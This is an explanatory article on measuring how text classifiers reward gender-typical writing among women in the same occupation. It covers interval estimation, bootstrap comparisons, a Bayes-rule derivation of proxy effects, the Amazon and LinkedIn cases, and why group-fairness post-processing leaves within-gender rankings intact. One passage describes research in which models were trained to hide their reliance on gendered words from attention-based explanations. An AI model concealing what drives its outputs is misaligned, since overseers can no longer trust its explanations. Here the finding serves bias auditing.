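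Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula was designed for Pearson correlations of normally distributed data. Tabatabai, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, use a wider margin that Bonett and Wright studied, replacing 1/√(n − 3) with √[(1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)], where r is the observed correlation. This widens the intervals to 0.66–0.94 and 0.08–0.72.

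Pohle and colleagues cite earlier work showing that approximations of this kind are inaccurate, and derive variance estimates that don't assume normal data. But these estimates rely on large samples, and they count even 50 observations as small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can also be unreliable in small samples. In simulations from *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015), bootstrap intervals for Spearman's correlation came close to their stated coverage only with about 50 observations or more. Those simulations used counts with many ties, so they may be too pessimistic for ρ, but any interval from 28 occupations is best read as approximate.

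The interval treats the 28 occupations as a random sample from a larger set, so it indicates how much ρ might change with other occupations of the same kind. But De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the most frequent occupations in their data, so the sample isn't random. If the question is only about these 28, the occupations are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the biographies and the models.

### Some r_c values are much noisier than others

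If scores and femininity are unrelated, the standard error of r_c is roughly 1/√n. For the 10,677 women professors in Cheng and Mackey's analysis, that is about 0.01. The test data contain about 350 rappers. If 35 were women, the standard error would be about 0.17, so an r_c of −0.30 could occasionally appear by chance. Yet rappers and professors count equally in ρ, and this noise adds random error to the ranking of occupations, which tends to pull ρ towards zero.

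Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of r_c for the same reason. Among the women professors, Cheng and Mackey found correlations of 0.09 to 0.11 with the bag-of-words classifiers. These were all highly significant, although values that small mean that only about 53% of pairs fall in the same order in both rankings. Among the 21 professors with non-binary pronouns, correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 were not significant. Cheng and Mackey also mark an r_c of −0.01 among the women professors as significant at the 1% level. This looks like an error, since the standard test gives a p-value above 0.1 even after allowing for rounding.

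Testing each of the 28 r_c values separately at the 5% level would produce 1.4 significant results on average, even for a classifier with no social norm bias. A confidence interval for each r_c, reported with the number of women used to calculate it, is more informative than a count of significant occupations.

### Comparing two classifiers with a paired bootstrap

In *Algorithms for Hiring*, a University of Texas article, Blumberg reports that Maria De-Arteaga suggests companies could use the measure to help choose between algorithms. To do that, a company needs to know whether two values of ρ really differ. The significance stars in Cheng and Mackey's results don't show this, because, as they explain in a footnote, the stars come from tests of whether each ρ is zero. Two classifiers can therefore both have two stars whether or not their values of ρ differ.

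Checking whether the two intervals overlap isn't a good test either, because both classifiers are measured on the same occupations. An unusual set of occupations that raises one ρ probably raises the other too, so the difference between them is more stable than either value alone.

A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. For each occupation, keep together its share of women and the r_c from each of the two classifiers, A and B.
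2. Draw 28 occupations at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate ρ for A and for B on that draw, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, that is evidence that the two classifiers differ in ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B. On Fisher's scale the difference is 0.28, and each value has a standard error of 0.2. An unpaired comparison treats the two errors as independent, which makes the difference only 1.0 times its standard error, and that could easily be chance. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison would make the difference 2.2 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence.

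The paired bootstrap treats each r_c as exact. *Monte Carlo error analyses of Spearman's rank test* (Curran, 2014), a guide for astronomers, describes three ways to estimate the uncertainty of a Spearman correlation: resampling the data points, shifting each one at random by its likely measurement error, or doing both. The equivalent of doing both here is to resample the occupations, then resample the women within each one and recalculate r_c. Both classifiers must use the same resampled women to preserve the pairing. The observed r_c values already contain noise and resampling the women adds more, so the resampled values of ρ will tend to be too close to zero. Reporting the results with and without resampling the women shows how much this step matters.

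### Ties and coarse scores

Ties occur when a classifier gives several women the same score, for example because the software rounds to two decimals or because many scores are 1.00. Tied women usually get the average of the ranks they share. The short formula is then wrong, so the correlation has to be calculated as the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The same applies to the bootstrap, because a draw of 28 occupations contains only about 18 different ones on average, and the repeats are tied.

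The short formula can be wrong by a large amount. Suppose only the classifier's decisions on the six surgeons remain, made with a score cut-off of 0.5. Surgeons A to E are accepted and share a rank of 4, while F is rejected and has a rank of 1. The Pearson correlation of the ranks is −0.655, but the short formula gives −0.143.

Even the correct value, −0.655, is weaker than the original −0.886. The only woman rejected is the one with the most feminine biography, but −0.655 is the strongest negative value possible with one rejection out of six. Pohle and colleagues explain that, with ties, even a perfect relation may not reach 1 or −1, and that adjusting for ties reduces this problem without removing it. They also show that different versions of Spearman's correlation can disagree. For the numbers of two plant species in 100 plots of rain forest, the correlation is 0.183 without an adjustment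 for ties and 0.222 with one.

A scale with a few more levels loses much less information. In simulations with 500 observations, *smartcor* (2026) found that reducing one pair of continuous variables to five levels each lowered moderate to strong Spearman correlations by about 0.05. An r_c based on ratings from 1 to 5 is therefore not directly comparable with one based on probabilities. Ties can also affect the error estimates. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman’s Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* found that MATLAB's built-in approximation differed considerably from bootstrap estimates when the variables had few distinct values.

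### Noise in the norm scorer

The norm scorer measures femininity imperfectly, and random errors in a measurement normally weaken its correlation with anything else. Statisticians call this attenuation. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives the classical formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904:

true correlation = observed correlation / (k₁ × k₂)

Each k is the correlation between a measured variable and the quantity it is meant to measure. The classifier's scores are the quantity being studied, so they contain no measurement error in this sense and their k is 1. If the norm scorer's k were 0.7, a true r_c of −0.30 would appear as about −0.21.

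Nobody knows the value of k for the norm scorer. It could be estimated from human readers' ratings of whole biographies, after correcting for disagreement among the readers. It can't be derived from the scorer's 68% accuracy at predicting pronouns, or from the 0.68 correlation with students' word ratings, which concerns single words. Without such an estimate, dividing r_c by a guessed k would only make the result look more precise than it is.

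The formula is also meant for Pearson correlations, and ranks behave somewhat differently. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) works out conditions under which measurement error biases rank correlations towards zero. It also proposes a correction that assumes small errors, but the norm scorer's errors are probably not small. There is some evidence that measurement error affects ranks less. Nybom and Stuhler used Swedish data to study how similar children's incomes are to their parents', and found considerably weaker attenuation in rank-based measures.

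Because of attenuation, a clearly negative r_c should understate the true association, but only if the scorer's errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) shows that correlated errors can inflate a correlation instead. Correlated errors are a real possibility here because the norm scorer and one of Cheng and Mackey's classifiers average the same kind of word embeddings and learn from the same biographies. If an embedding wrongly places a hospital's name close to both masculine and surgical words, every woman who mentions that hospital gets a lower femininity score and a higher surgeon score. This produces a negative correlation that is unrelated to how these women write. A norm scorer built on a different representation of the text would be less likely to share the error.

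The effect on ρ depends on how the noise varies between occupations. If the noise shrinks every r_c by the same factor, ρ doesn't change, as in the example where every r_c was divided by ten. But the weighting used to train the norm scorer gives very unbalanced occupations less influence, so the scorer may be noisiest there. That would pull r_c towards zero in the most male-dominated and most female-dominated occupations, and could lower ρ.

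### A procedure for running and reporting the measurement

1. **Use held-out biographies.** Train the classifier and the norm scorers on one part of the data and calculate all correlations on another. A model may have memorised its training texts, in which case its scores for them would mostly be close to 0 or 1 and would reflect little of how women's biographies differ.
2. **Train several norm scorers.** Vary the random starting point, the representation of the text and the words included, and make at least one scorer that doesn't share the classifier's representation. Report the range of results from all of them. Choosing the scorer with the strongest correlation would exaggerate the effect.
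3. **Calculate r_c for the women in each occupation.** Use the classifier's scores rather than its yes-or-no decisions, and average the ranks of tied scores. Report every r_c with an interval and the number of women. Decide before looking at the results how many women an occupation needs to be included.
4. **Do the same for men, with the same femininity scores.** An r_c of −0.30 for both women and men surgeons would suggest that the classifier favours masculine writing whoever the person is. If it were −0.30 for women and close to zero for men, only women would lose by writing in a more feminine way.
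5. **Report the size of the effect.** For each occupation, give the average score and the share of people correctly recognised in the most and least feminine quarters of the biographies, separately for women and men. The TPR gap belongs in the same table.
6. **Calculate ρ for women and for men.** Use the share of women in both cases so that the signs mean the same thing. Give intervals, and plot r_c against the share of women.
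7. **Compare classifiers with a paired bootstrap over occupations.** Use the same test biographies and norm scorers for each classifier, and report the difference in ρ with its interval. Compare the r_c values too, since a method can shrink them all without changing ρ.

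## Why would an accurate classifier reward gender-typical writing?

A classifier can favour gender-typical writing even if nobody intends it and its training has no flaw. Training rewards a model for using whatever in the text helps predict the occupation. Gender helps because most occupations have far more of one gender than the other. Scrubbing removes the plainest signs of gender, so words that hint at it become more useful, to the disadvantage of people whose biographies contain them. The derivation below uses Bayes' rule to show how this works and how large the effect can be. Some of its numbers are invented, so it doesn't estimate the effect in any real classifier.

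### One phrase and two occupations

Suppose a classifier labels each biography as a surgeon's or a nurse's. A certain phrase appears in 2% of women's biographies and 0.1% of men's, and within each gender surgeons and nurses use it equally often. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons, as in the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, and 90% of the nurses, close to the 90.9% that *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) gives.

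Bayes' rule describes how the phrase should change the odds, meaning the probability of "surgeon" divided by the probability of "nurse":

new odds = old odds × P(phrase | surgeon) / P(phrase | nurse)

If the classifier can't see gender, each of these probabilities is an average over the women and men in the occupation:

P(phrase | surgeon) = 0.146 × 0.02 + 0.854 × 0.001 = 0.00377

P(phrase | nurse) = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0181

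The ratio is 0.21, so the phrase cuts the odds of "surgeon" to about a fifth. But the ratio is 1 among women (0.02/0.02) and also 1 among men. Once we know a person's gender, the phrase gives no further information about their occupation. It lowers the odds only because it is evidence that the person is a woman, and women are much rarer among surgeons than among nurses.

If a biography lacks the phrase, the ratio is (1 − 0.00377)/(1 − 0.0181), or about 1.01. Most women's biographies lack it, so these women's odds barely change.

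If the classifier can see gender, it multiplies every woman's odds of being a surgeon by 0.146/0.90, or 0.16, and every man's by 0.854/0.10, or 8.5, and the phrase doesn't change the odds further. The table gives these multipliers and, in brackets, the resulting probability of "surgeon" when the classifier starts from even odds.

| Person | Gender hidden | Gender visible |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with the phrase | 0.21 (17%) | 0.16 (14%) |
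| Woman without the phrase | 1.01 (50%) | 0.16 (14%) |
| Man with the phrase | 0.21 (17%) | 8.5 (90%) |
| Man without the phrase | 1.01 (50%) | 8.5 (90%) |

Hiding gender raises every woman's score in this example, most of them by a great deal, but women with the phrase gain almost nothing. Both groups of women are equally likely to be surgeons (14%), yet women without the phrase now score 50% and women with it score 17%. Hiding gender has replaced a penalty on all women with a penalty on the women whose biographies reveal their gender, and on the few men who use the phrase.

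### An inference of gender inside the score

The hidden-gender score can also be written as an average of the two scores that the classifier would give if it knew the person's gender:

P(surgeon | text) = P(woman | text) × P(surgeon | text, woman) + P(man | text) × P(surgeon | text, man)

In the example, the phrase raises the probability that the person is a woman from 52% to 96%. The scores for a known woman and a known man stay at 14% and 90%, so the average falls to 0.96 × 0.14 + 0.04 × 0.90, or 17%. Any model that predicts as well as the text allows will give this score, even without inferring gender as a separate step.

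*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses the general form of this equation. European rules prohibit insurers from using gender to set prices, but a price based on everything except gender still contains an implicit guess at it. The paper's remedy is to average the two known-gender predictions, using fixed weights that don't depend on the customer's other details. In the surgeon example, this would give everyone a score of 50%, with or without the phrase, so the penalty comes entirely from the guess. The remedy requires gender data for at least some of the people in the training data.

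### From one phrase to a femininity score

Few biographies contain a phrase that is twenty times as common among women, but weaker hints add up. Let L be the probability of a text's gendered wording if the writer's subject is a woman, divided by its probability if the subject is a man. If the shares of women are p among surgeons and q among nurses, the odds of "surgeon" change by a factor of

(pL + 1 − p) / (qL + 1 − q)

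One word that is twice as common in women's biographies (L = 2) gives a factor of 0.60. Five such words, if they occur independently within each gender, give L = 32 and a factor of 0.19. The penalty for a biography that is clearly a woman's is p/q, or 0.16, and the factor can't fall below that however strong the hints are.

The femininity score, G, fits into the same formula. Cheng and Mackey weight women and men equally within each occupation when they train the norm scorer, so for an ideal scorer, L = G/(1 − G).

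| Femininity score | Factor applied to the odds of surgeon against nurse |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.35 |
| 0.30 | 1.89 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 |

The factor falls steadily as femininity rises, so the derivation predicts a negative within-occupation correlation for surgeons. For nurses, the factors are the reciprocals, so the correlation is positive. If two occupations have the same share of women, the factor is always 1. Across many occupations, this pattern would produce the positive cross-occupation correlation that Cheng and Mackey look for. The correlation wouldn't be perfect, because biographies also contain different information about the job.

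How much the factor affects a particular woman depends on that other evidence. If her biography describes years of operations and the odds of "surgeon" are already 1,000 to 1, the phrase lowers her probability from 99.9% to 99.5%, and the classifier still predicts "surgeon". If a short, vague biography leaves the odds at 2 to 1, the phrase lowers her probability from 67% to 29%, and the classifier predicts "nurse". Women whose biographies say little about their work are therefore most at risk of being misclassified.

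Surgeon and nurse are an extreme pair, and real classifiers often have to separate occupations with more similar shares of women. If the alternative were an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the phrase would still multiply the odds of "surgeon" by 0.36.

### Do real classifiers behave this way?

There is good evidence for the part of the derivation that concerns visible gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the gendered words in women's biographies for male ones, some wrong predictions became right. Changes from "professor" to "surgeon" and from "physician" to "surgeon" were among the most prominent. An and colleagues put different first names into the same biographies and ran more than 12 million prompts through four language models. In occupations dominated by one gender, the models identified people's occupations correctly more often when the name matched that gender.

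The hidden-gender half depends on two conditions. The first is that the text still reveals gender after scrubbing. The norm scorer's accuracy shows that this holds for biographies, and it seems to hold for newer, machine-written text too. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for candidates of randomly assigned gender. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time.

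The other condition is that the occupation classifier uses those remaining signs as a substitute for gender. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes a test that compares how much a model uses the suspected substitute when trained with and without access to the sensitive attribute. If a model relies on a word less when it has gender as an input, the word was probably standing in for gender. The phrase in the derivation fully passes this test, since its factor goes from 0.21 to 1 when gender is added.

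De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a version of this test on their recurrent network, which has an attention mechanism that gives each word in a biography a weight in the prediction. They took as likely substitutes the words that had counted most in predicting gender from scrubbed biographies, such as "women" and "husband". In all 28 occupations, an occupation classifier trained on scrubbed biographies gave more weight to "women" than one trained on the original biographies. Other candidate words followed the same pattern, although the increase was smaller for "wife" and "husband".

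The network trained on scrubbed biographies also gave a lot of attention to "she" in unscrubbed ones, even though the word never appeared in its training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word embeddings, which let a model that has learned to respond to "women" respond to "she" as well. Scrubbing the training data therefore isn't enough if the classifier is later used on texts that still contain pronouns.

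Attention weights are imperfect evidence of what a model relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians in the same dataset. They first removed most of the women surgeons and men physicians so that gender would be a strong clue. A simple model gave 51% of its attention to gendered words and was right 96.3% of the time. When they penalised attention to those words during training, it fell to 1.3%, but accuracy was still 96.2%. Accuracy would have been 93.8% without the gendered words, so the model was evidently still using them.

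This doesn't overturn De-Arteaga and colleagues' result, because nobody trained their network to hide anything. But it means the size of a change in attention is a poor guide to the size of its effect on predictions. In a recurrent network, the attention on a word also reflects information from the words around it. A more direct test would be to delete "women" from the biographies and measure how much the scores change.

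Tschantz points out that some training methods spread weight over all the features that carry the same information. In one of his examples, ridge regression gives a feature a coefficient of 1 when it is the only one available, but 0.5 when an equally good feature is present. The bag-of-words and word-embedding classifiers of De-Arteaga and colleagues discourage large coefficients in the same way, so they would probably keep some weight on the phrase even with pronouns in the text. Including pronouns may therefore not remove the penalty as completely as the derivation suggests.

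### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example from industry is a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes how a team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral.

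The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Both effects fit the same formula, in which a word that is more common among men has an L below 1 and raises the odds in a male-dominated job. The models also gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as the ability to program. Shared skills don't help to separate candidates, so differences in wording can have more influence.

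Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The derivation shows why: several weak hints of gender can bias a model as much as one strong hint.

The Amazon case is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may seem. Dastin doesn't say exactly what outcome the models were trained to predict or whether their inputs included applicants' names. If past recruiters had preferred men, the models could have learned that preference, which differs from inferring gender to predict an occupation correctly. Apart from the bias, the project also failed because the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked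 at its recommendations.

### Word weights and the limit of the derivation

Cheng and Mackey looked for gendered words in the coefficients of their classifiers. In a bag-of-words model, each word has its own coefficient, so adding a word with a negative coefficient for "surgeon" lowers the surgeon score. They examined the six occupations with the most unequal numbers of women and men: surgeon, software engineer, composer, nurse, dietitian and yoga teacher. They kept words with a large weight in both the occupation classifier and the norm scorer. For a classifier trained on women and men together, these words were "miss", "mom", "wife", "mother" and "husband".

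The derivation predicts this, although the analysis considers each word separately and would miss effects that depend on combinations of words. Cheng and Mackey don't report the sign of each word's weight in each occupation, so the list shows that these words mattered but not whom they helped.

A second list is for "decoupled" classifiers, which use one model for women and another for men. It contains "girls", "women", "gender", "loves", "mother", "romance", "daughter", "sister" and "female". These words are harder to explain as substitutes for gender, because everyone in the women's training data is a woman, so a word can't help the model by revealing the writer's gender. Some of the weights may be noise, but others probably reflect real differences in how often women in different occupations use these words.

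The derivation rules out such differences by assuming that gendered wording is unrelated to occupation within each gender. That assumption is doubtful because specialties differ. A women's health specialist, for example, has a professional reason to write "women".

Dropping the assumption can change the result in either direction. If women nurses use the phrase more often than women surgeons do, part of the penalty reflects real evidence about the job and would remain even if the classifier were given gender. The result is more troubling if women surgeons use the phrase more often. Suppose it appears in 5% of women surgeons' biographies and 1% of women nurses', while men's rates stay at 0.1%. Among women, the phrase then multiplies the odds of "surgeon" by five. But a classifier that isn't given gender would still multiply them by 0.90, slightly penalising women for a phrase that, among women,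 is evidence of being a surgeon.

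## Why can a classifier meet a group fairness target and still favour gender-typical people?

Group fairness targets such as equality of opportunity concern the rates at which a classifier correctly recognises women and men in an occupation, while social norm bias concerns which women score higher than others. The simplest way to meet the target is to keep the classifier's scores and apply a lower threshold (the score needed for a yes) to women. This can close the gap in true positive rates between women and men in every occupation. But each woman's score stays the same, so the correlation within each occupation between women's scores and how closely they fit gender norms doesn't change.

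### Separate thresholds keep the order within each gender

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, divides an automated decision into a prediction and a rule that turns the prediction into a decision. Separate thresholds are a form of post-processing, which changes the rule and leaves the prediction alone. If s(x) is the score of biography x and t_g is the threshold for gender g, the rule is

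yes if s(x) > t_g, otherwise no

Hardt and colleagues show that equality of opportunity needs only one fixed threshold for each group.

With a threshold of 0.65 for everyone, the classifier recognises A, B and C of the six women surgeons in the earlier example, so the women's TPR is 50%. If it recognises five of six men, the men's TPR is 83%. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.50 adds D and E, which raises the women's TPR to 83% and closes the gap. The classifier still misses F, who has the most feminine biography of the six, and the correlation between scores and femininity is still −0.886.

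Changing the threshold doesn't change r_c, because r_c depends only on the classifier's scores and the femininity scores of the women in an occupation, and the threshold affects neither. The share of women, p_c, doesn't depend on the threshold either, so the cross-occupation correlation ρ also stays the same. This holds for any thresholds and any dataset.

Some systems adjust the scores and keep a single threshold. The result is the same if the adjustment is a strictly increasing function h, because then

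s(a) < s(b) exactly when h(s(a)) < h(s(b))

The adjustment doesn't change r_c for women, because each woman keeps her rank and Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks. It can use a different function for men, since r_c compares women only with other women. In the table, the adjustment multiplies each woman's odds by 13/7, which raises a score of 0.50 to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.65 for everyone, the classifier then recognises the same five women.

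| Surgeon | Femininity score | Original score | Adjusted score | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 4 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 5 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 2 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 3 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1 |

The proof covers one occupation's scores at a time. The order can change if a system adjusts the scores for several occupations and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose one woman scores 0.40 for surgeon and 0.60 for nurse, and another scores 0.35 for surgeon and 0.65 for physician. If the system doubles all nurse scores and rescales, the first woman's surgeon score falls to 0.25 and the second woman's stays at 0.35. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues mostly avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each occupation. Their post-processed classifiers have an RMS gap of zero and the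 same correlations as the original classifiers. This result follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence of how large the correlations are.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that if a score is the best possible prediction from a person's features and group, no classifier that meets the group target can be more accurate than one made by post-processing, using only the score and the group. A developer who cares only about accuracy and the group target then has no reason to reorder anyone. But the guarantee doesn't cover a classifier trained on scrubbed biographies, because its scores don't use gender. In the surgeon-or-nurse example, such a classifier gave women with a certain phrase in their biographies a much lower score than other women who were equally likely to be surgeons, and lowering the threshold for women doesn't bring the two scores closer together.

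### Decisions can change even though the scores don't

A lower threshold still helps some women with more feminine biographies. For the six surgeons, the effect on decisions shrinks as the threshold falls and disappears once everyone passes:

| Women's threshold | Women recognised | Their average femininity score | r_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A, B, C | 0.32 | −0.886 |
| 0.50 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | −0.886 |
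| 0.25 | All six | 0.53 | −0.886 |

How much the women gain depends on how the developer closes the gap. The developer could also meet the parity target by raising the men's threshold until the classifier recognises only three of the six men. That would change no decisions about women, so D, E and F would remain unrecognised.

The order can matter even when all six women pass. If a recruiter sorts them by score, F will be last on the list, and the recruiter may stop reading before reaching her.

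### Changing decisions at random

Equalized odds, the stricter condition of Hardt and colleagues, requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. One fixed threshold for each group may not equalize both rates, so their method sometimes uses chance. Within a group, it accepts everyone above an upper threshold, rejects everyone below a lower one and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. Among women, a higher score therefore never lowers the chance of acceptance, although a woman between the thresholds may be rejected while a lower-scoring woman is accepted.

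A cruder version needs only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) describes it as working out how many decisions to change in each group and then picking the people at random. Suppose it starts from the threshold of 0.65 and accepts each of D, E and F with a probability of 2/3. On average it recognises five of the six women, matching the men. F has the same chance as D and E, although her score is much lower. If the three draws are independent, F is accepted while at least one of D and E is rejected in 37% of runs.

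This weakens the link between femininity and decisions a little more than the lower threshold does, because F now has some chance of being accepted. But A, B and C are still certain to be accepted, and the outcome for the others is arbitrary. Goethals and colleagues point out that different people can gain or lose each time the procedure runs. Comparing scores won't reveal any of this, because the scores haven't changed. In Goethals and colleagues' tests on five datasets, all three post-processing methods left the ranking by score unchanged, including the one that changed decisions at random.

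All of these methods produce what Hardt and colleagues call a derived predictor, whose decisions depend on the text only through the score:

P(yes | score, gender, text) = P(yes | score, gender)

Two women with the same score therefore have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their biographies contain. If feminine wording has lowered one woman's score, the method can't raise her chance of acceptance without raising it equally for every other woman with that score.

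### LinkedIn's re-ranking system

The best-documented large-scale use of this approach is in LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a system that changes the order in which women and men appear in the results. For each search, it calculates each gender's share of all candidates who match the recruiter's criteria and tries to keep that share throughout the list. If a gender's share is p, the first k results should include at least pk people of that gender, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up.

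The algorithm sorts each gender's candidates by the model's score and fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring person left in that gender. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring person left in any gender that hasn't reached its maximum. Because the algorithm takes each gender's candidates in score order, it never places a lower-scoring woman above a higher-scoring one.

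Suppose the six surgeons match a search along with nine men who all score above 0.95. Women are 40% of the 15 candidates. The algorithm puts them in these places:

| Place | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | A | C | B | E | D | F |
| Femininity score | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Women take two of the first five places and four of the first ten, which is 40% each time. Without the re-ranking, all nine men would rank above the women. But the two women in the top five both have biographies from the less feminine half, and F is still last.

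LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the system to all users of its recruiting product. Geyik and colleagues preferred post-processing partly because it works with any model and is easy to add to an existing system. They also found it easier than removing bias from the training data, where other features can still reveal gender.

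LinkedIn re-ranked candidates twice. One model selected a shorter list, and a second model scored the people on it again. The final order within each gender therefore followed the second model's scores, but a woman with a low score from the first model might not have made the shorter list.

The study didn't test whether scores within a gender depended on gender norms. It shows that a method unable to remove social norm bias was widely used, but it doesn't show that LinkedIn's rankings had this bias. Behzad and colleagues describe the method as LinkedIn's practice in 2019 and caution that the system may have changed since. Their own audit, published in 2025, found minority groups under-represented near the top of many searches.

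### Should the order within a gender stay the same?

Some researchers consider keeping the order within each group an advantage. *Within-Group Fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) gives the example of two women applying to a college. The original model accepts one and rejects the other, but a model trained to treat women and men equally reverses the two decisions. The woman who loses her place could reasonably complain that a measure meant to help women has harmed her. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues require the fair model to rank people within each group the same way as the original model.

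This makes sense only if the original order was fair. Kim and colleagues assume that the training data contain no historical bias between people in the same group, which social norm bias would violate. They acknowledge that this assumption needs more debate.

Goethals and colleagues compare a model's biased scores with the fair probabilities that people would have without the bias. They prove that a separate threshold for each group can reproduce every optimal fair decision if, and only if, the biased scores rank people within each group in the same order as the fair probabilities. In their example, women earn 10% less than men at every level of education. A model trained on these data gives each woman 90% of the score of a man with the same education, so a threshold 10% lower for women corrects the bias completely.

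The correction fails if the penalty varies between women. If F deserves a higher score than D but gets a lower one, the classifier can't recognise F at any threshold without also recognising D. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the classifier ranks people correctly within each gender. A negative r_c isn't enough to show that the ranking is wrong, because feminine wording might also carry real information about someone's work.

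### Two separate independence conditions

The logic is easiest to see in terms of independence. Let S be the score for an occupation, Y the true occupation, A gender and G the femininity score, and let ⊥ mean "is independent of". A strong form of group fairness requires

S ⊥ A | Y

Among surgeons, for example, the scores of women and men must then have the same distribution. This is more demanding than a TPR gap of zero at one threshold, because it makes the gap zero at every threshold that women and men share. The absence of social norm bias is a different condition:

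S ⊥ G | A, Y

This means that among women surgeons, knowing how feminine a biography is tells us nothing about its score, and the same goes for men.

A classifier can satisfy group fairness and still show social norm bias. For example, it might score 100 women and 100 men who are all surgeons, giving 0.9 to 50 people in each group and 0.4 to the other 50. Any shared threshold then gives both genders the same TPR. But the 50 women who score 0.9 could be those with the least feminine biographies, so women's scores would still depend on how feminine their biographies are.

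The reverse implication fails too. If every woman scored 0.2 less than a comparable man regardless of how she wrote, scores would be unrelated to femininity among women, but there would be a gap between women and men. To rule out both problems, we need

S ⊥ (A, G) | Y

which is equivalent to the two conditions together.

Hardt and colleagues prove a related limit on all criteria that depend only on group, outcome and score. They describe two situations that seem very different in fairness. In one, the best score relies partly on a stand-in for group membership, such as the profession of someone's great-great-grandfather. In the other, it relies only on something that directly predicts the outcome, such as income for repaying a loan. Groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no such criterion can distinguish them. Even access to the features isn't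 enough to distinguish them without assumptions about what the features mean. Similarly, r_c adds information about femininity, but calling the result a bias requires judging that femininity is irrelevant to the job.

### Criteria that can detect the difference

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Krishna and colleagues state it as a limit on how fast predictions can change:

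distance between two predictions ≤ L × distance between the two people

where L is a constant. Suppose experts compare the careers of surgeons A and F and judge them to be 0.1 apart, and L is 1. Their scores may then differ by at most 0.1, but they differ by 0.65, which is a clear violation. The difficulty is in choosing the measure of distance, as Hardt and colleagues note. A measure based on all the words in a biography would count feminine wording as a real difference between the two women and might allow the gap.

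Subgroup fairness applies a group criterion to many smaller groups at once. Kearns and colleagues developed it in 2018 to address "fairness gerrymandering", where a model looks fair for women and men overall but not for subgroups within them. For TPRs, it requires roughly

P(recognised | surgeon, in subgroup) = P(recognised | surgeon)

for every subgroup in a chosen collection. Whether this detects social norm bias depends on the collection. Subgroups based on gender, race and age could miss it entirely, while "women in the top third of femininity scores" would target it directly. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues see their own contribution as focusing on one specific harm to subgroups and giving a practical way to assess it.

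Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also introduced in 2018, checks whether scores are accurate as probabilities within many subgroups. Among women with feminine biographies who score 80% for surgeon, about 80% should be surgeons. The classifier in the surgeon-or-nurse example fails this test. Women with the phrase score 17% and women without it score 50%, but only 14% of each group are surgeons, so the score is nearly right for women with the phrase and far too high for women without it.

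Correcting the scores would give all the women 14% and the men 90%. This would remove the difference among the women but restore the penalty on women as a whole. A classifier can also satisfy multicalibration and still have a correlation that r_c would flag. If women with feminine biographies are surgeons less often, accurate probabilities for them are lower, so women surgeons with such biographies will tend to get lower scores. Hardt and colleagues cite a similar conflict at the group level, where scores that are calibrated within each group generally don't satisfy equalized odds.

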